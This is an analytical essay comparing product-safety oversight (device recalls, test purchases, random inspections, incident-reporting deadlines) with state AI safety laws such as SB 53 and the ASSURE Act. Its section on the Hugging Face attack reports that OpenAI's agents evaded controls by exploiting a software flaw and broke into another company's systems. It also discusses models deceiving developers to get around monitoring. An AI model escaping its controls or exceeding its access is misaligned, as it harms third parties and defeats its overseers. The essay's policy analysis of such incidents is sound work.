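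But auditors who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their views. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and normally moves them after at most seven years. AI auditors would probably need to rotate faster, which would conflict with the need for auditors who understand a complicated company. If the state assigns auditors, they at least don't have to fear losing the client, though they may still find it awkward to criticize staff they have befriended.

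Redactions can also weaken an audit. Amodei would let Anthropic remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right concedes too much to the company. But a complete ban on redactions would be hard to defend when a report discusses weapons. A better answer is for the evaluator to publish its own view of whether the redactions to the developer's risk report were appropriate and how much they mattered. Anthropic's policy proposal, published in June 2026, includes this measure, according to the committee's analysis of SB 813.

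Finally, an audit could reassure people more than it should. A customer may take "independently audited" to mean "safe" and not read far enough to learn that the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. For example, a developer audited each January could advertise the result in November for a model that the auditor had never seen.

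They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Illinois could achieve part of this without a new law if auditors stated in their reports exactly which models they had examined and when the examination ended. The act doesn't prohibit this, but a developer may prefer an auditor who doesn't insist on it.

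## Checking the product after release

Self-certification lets most products reach buyers without an outside check, on the assumption that someone will correct mistakes later. That works only if people notice the harm, connect it to the product and act before many others get hurt. Recalls are the usual measure of how often products need correcting, and researchers have used them to compare the ways medical devices reach the market.

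### Recalls of medical devices

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct comparison of the EU and the US. The researchers tracked 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that gained a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the devices approved first in the EU and 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, the researchers estimated that EU-first devices had 2.9 times the risk of an alert or recall, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

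The result fits the view that Europe let devices in earlier and on weaker evidence. But the country that approves a device second can learn from the first, so use in European patients partly served as a test for American ones. A third of the devices did not gain US approval during the study, perhaps in some cases because problems had already appeared in Europe. High-risk devices in the EU needed review by a notified body, so the study mostly compares two kinds of outside review. It provides little evidence about devices whose makers themselves declare that they comply. The EU has since tightened its rules.

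In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) traced 113 US recalls from 2005 to 2009 that FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had full premarket approval, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the approval process needed reform.

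The 71% looks less damning given how many devices take each route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017 but only 310 new ones with premarket approval. By the end of 2019, 10.7% of the cleared devices and 27.1% of the approved ones had been recalled. For the most serious recalls, which FDA calls class I, the figures were 0.8% and 5.2%.

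Devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with, and FDA more often orders further studies of them after approval, which find more faults. The clinical trials themselves presumably do not make devices more dangerous. A fair comparison would need similar devices to go through both kinds of review, which FDA's classification largely prevents. So we cannot determine from either study how many recalls a stricter review would have prevented.

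Even the strictest premarket review misses many faults. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices that won premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. According to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, 35% of them had a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, most often a design problem, but few features of the devices or their trials predicted which devices would be recalled.

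Under 510(k) clearance, a recall may not stop the next firm from repeating the fault, because a maker can use a recalled device as the predicate for a new one. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) examined cleared devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own. New devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall as matched devices based on other predicates.

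*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) found a similar but smaller effect among 35,176 cleared devices. About 11% had a recall. The chance of a recall was nine percentage points higher when a maker cited predicates with three or more recalls still open, though fewer than 1% of makers did so. Neither study proves that the predicate caused the later recall. Some kinds of device may fail more often, and a new ventilator will usually have an older ventilator as its predicate. Matching should remove some of that effect, but perhaps not all. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask any maker that cites a recalled device to show how it removed the fault.

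### What recall counts miss

A company can withdraw a dangerous product without a recall. Dubin and colleagues point out that Bayer took its Essure sterilization implant off the market this way, so Essure would not appear in their count. The official severity of a recall can also be a poor guide to the harm a product did. The recall of DePuy's ASR hip was only class II, the middle category, although the hip did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was class I.

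Counts also rise when people report more. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites British data from 2006 to 2010, when manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 a year to 757 while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so more reporting probably explains most of the rise. The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports a record 4,671 alerts about dangerous consumer goods, 13% more than the year before. The increase could reflect more dangerous goods, more inspections, or both.

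A product with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may be monitoring it. An AI developer that reports no incidents gives the public little information unless someone else could have found any.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Medical devices that contain AI provide the closest evidence on AI products tested by their makers. Nearly all enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require a trial on new patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's public FDA summary reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. The odds of a recall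 were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This suggests ordinary use quickly exposed faults that the makers' tests had missed. But many AI devices were new when the study ended, so they could only have had early recalls, which would raise the share. About 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

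A later study is less clear about validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled.

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold gap between the first two rows shrinks when the model includes other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of the recalls may therefore have had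 little to do with AI.

The most common problem among the recalled devices concerned how people used them. A maker's test can easily miss this, because the maker's staff know how the software is meant to be used. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries and an FDA database of problem reports. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so anyone relying on those records for a warning would have missed about half the recalls. Some reports, however, may have used product names that the search did not match.

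These studies offer only weak support for clinical testing before sale, because a maker that runs a proper trial may also be more careful in other ways. They also concern narrow tools that doctors use on identifiable patients. Another scan often reveals a wrong diagnosis, but a chatbot's bad advice may leave no record that a doctor or regulator will see.

### Test purchases of self-declared products

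Authorities can buy consumer goods and test them without waiting for injuries. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* describes the EU's 2024 joint campaign, in which authorities collected 656 products of seven kinds, from high chairs to children's bicycles, and 346 failed to meet the requirements. The products included string lights, whose makers can apply the CE mark on their own declaration under EU law on low-voltage equipment. Of 87 sets, 42 (48%) failed at least one laboratory test, usually on the wiring. The authorities judged that nine sets posed a serious risk.

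Newer results look worse. In the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026), 53 of 88 toys from 13 countries (60%) failed laboratory tests. Counting toys with missing warnings, markings or instructions raised the number of failures to 71. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* found that 83% of the home electronics that exceeded limits on hazardous substances had a CE mark. This is not the share of CE-marked products that failed.

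None of these campaigns measured the general failure rate, because the inspectors targeted products they suspected were unsafe. Suppose a market has 1,000 models of toaster, and 100 of them come from sellers that inspectors already distrust. If 40 of those 100 are unsafe and only 10 of the other 900 are, the market's true failure rate is 5%. Inspectors who buy only from the distrusted sellers will find a rate of 40%. Targeting those sellers helps inspectors remove dangerous toasters, but a newspaper that reported "40% of toasters unsafe" would overstate the market's failure rate eightfold.

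In the UK, local officials picked 583 products for safety testing in 2024–25, mostly using local intelligence, and 464 failed. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which reports the results in its *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, says they cannot show how well products comply nationally.

Where inspectors buy products also affects the pass rate. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* describes tests of 89 activity toys. Only 8% of the 62 bought online passed, compared with 37% of the 27 bought in shops, for an overall pass rate of 17%. If nine in ten of the toys had come from shops, and the pass rates for online and shop purchases had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 34%.

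Self-declaration doesn't explain all the failures. Gas appliances need a notified body's examination before sale, yet the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 failed, 31 of them on performance. Those 31 are 42% of the sample, not far below the string lights' 48%. A notified body's approval of a design therefore doesn't guarantee that the products sold in shops meet the requirements. Both samples were probably targeted, so the similar rates don't show that outside examination is useless.

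Checks after release also depend on someone acting on the failures they find. The British office could match only 213 of the 464 failures to records in the national product safety database. Nearly all of those had led to some action, most often a seizure, but the database cannot show whether anyone acted on the other 251.

To find the true failure rate, an authority would have to buy products at random. About 200 purchases would be enough to estimate a 5% failure rate to within roughly three percentage points. Most of the money would go on testing safe products, which is hard to justify on a small budget, but without some random purchases nobody can tell whether self-certification generally works.

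For AI, a regulator could open an ordinary customer account and test whatever model the public gets. This would keep a developer from submitting a specially tuned version for the test, but it would not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

### Random inspections of workplaces

Some of the best evidence that public checks change firms' behavior comes from workplace safety. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident, and injuries would probably fall after an unusually bad year anyway. Simply comparing injuries before and after the visit can therefore overstate the effect of the inspection.

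California's workplace safety agency had chosen some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoid this problem. Their 2012 *Science* paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

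Inspectors normally arrive without notice, so a firm cannot prepare for the visit as PIP did for its auditors. The study measures only what happened at the firms that inspectors visited, not whether other firms became more careful for fear of a visit or whether random selection protects workers better than targeting the worst firms.

The result may not fully apply to AI. A workplace inspector can see that a saw is missing a guard and order the owner to fit one. Nobody has an equally settled list of requirements for a safe AI laboratory, but an inspector could still check some things on the spot, such as whether a supposedly isolated test computer can reach the internet.

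### How soon a firm must report harm

Authorities cannot inspect everything, so they rely on firms to report problems. A US company that makes, imports or sells a consumer product must tell CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. The company must report even if no one has been hurt. If it is unsure whether it needs to report, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

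Reporting to the agency doesn't guarantee a fast correction. In February 2018, Fisher-Price told CPSC about 14 deaths involving the Rock 'n Play, but it didn't recall the product until nearly 14 months later. CPSC must also generally give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before publishing information that identifies the firm's product, which can delay a warning.

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have caused or contributed to. In the US they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have a separate duty to report, so the system doesn't depend entirely on the maker's honesty. FDA puts many of these reports in a public database, which Ren and colleagues searched.

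The state AI laws have short deadlines but a much narrower trigger.

| Rule | What the firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, among other things | 24 hours, after a short investigation if needed |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases |
| EU medical devices | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
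| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois took its definitions from the same template as California and New York, so its reporting duty probably leaves out the same kinds of incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

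According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use of a model. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

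Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and starting in January 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary without names. Customers will therefore not be able to use California's records to compare AI models, as hospitals can with problem reports on infusion pumps.

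### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the kind of event an incident law seems meant to cover. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met SB 53's threshold. As a result, much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from reports that the companies chose to make. Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill that would close this gap, so she has a reason to stress it, but SB 53's definition supports her claim.

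The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

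The attack apparently injured nobody, which rules out the first and third. The second seems to require catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

That leaves the fourth. OpenAI's agents got around its controls by exploiting a software flaw, which a court might not consider deceiving the developer. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were in a test of hacking skill designed to bring out that kind of behavior, though it had not asked them to attack a real company. Someone would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting it, but a company that did not would have a reasonable defense.

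The gap was deliberate. The committee lists, among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, one that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Companies had a fair reason to want a narrow definition, since a flood of trivial reports would help nobody. But FDA's rule on malfunctions shows that a law can cover near misses without covering every minor fault, by requiring reports of events that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. An AI agent escaping its test environment and breaking into a company would easily meet that standard.

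SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold but does not require them to. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were apparently below that threshold, so Anthropic would not have been legally required to report a serious incident involving one of them.

The EU Code would probably have covered the attack, because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury. The ASSURE Act would extend California's duty to losses of control like those of summer 2026. It would cut the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and let the state issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. After an hour, a company may still be working out what its agents have done, so the first reports would often be wrong, but SB 53 already allows developers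 to amend them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

### When later correction can work

A product can be corrected after sale only if someone traces the harm to it, the maker can recall or repair it, and engineers can reproduce the failure to learn what to fix. These conditions hold to different degrees for different uses of AI.

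| Case | Can outsiders trace the harm? | Can the maker recall it? | Can engineers repeat the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household product | Often | Slowly and never completely | Usually |
| AI model on the developer's servers, ordinary use | Sometimes | Yes, within hours | Often, if the developer keeps the exact version and the conversation |
| The same model, deliberate misuse | Rarely without the developer's records | Yes, but not the help it has already given | Yes, but attackers change their methods |
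| Open weights | Rarely | No | Yes, by anyone with a copy |
| Internal use | Only if the harm reaches someone else | Yes, but not what the model has already done | By the developer |

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace a faulty version for every customer at once. Physical products are harder to replace. CPSC counted eight deaths in Rock 'n Plays after the recall, presumably because families had kept theirs or bought them second-hand. Easy replacement is a good argument for lighter checks before release when the likely harm is small and users will complain, as when a model gives wrong answers about tax.

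The argument is much weaker for misuse, because the person who knows that the model helped has a strong reason to hide it. The victim of a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, if any did. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but will check it only if it suspects something. Withdrawing the model does not remove instructions that someone has already copied. Redesigning a loose crib bolt fixes that bolt, but a repair to a model may not last, because an attacker whose method stops working will try another.

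A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters for anyone to download. The developer can remove the files from its own site but can't control the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards with further training. It usually has no record of what people do with the model on their own computers. Openness helps with diagnosis because independent researchers can rerun a failure without asking permission, but they can't make anyone install the corrected version. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has an especially strong reason to test thoroughly before release.

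Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see, because no customer can complain and the developer controls nearly all the evidence. The July attack became public because it hit Hugging Face. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's research systems, the public might never have learned of it. Because the developer can stop its own model quickly once it knows of a problem, monitoring and a duty to report near misses are more valuable here than a power to order recalls.

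Even perfect tracing and instant recall would not be enough for the harms that the state AI laws address. Manufacturers learned to make safer cribs partly from accidents that each hurt one child. That process is grim, but society could survive the early failures and learn from them. If a single incident killed thousands of people, the lesson would come too late, so preventing those harms depends mainly on testing before release.
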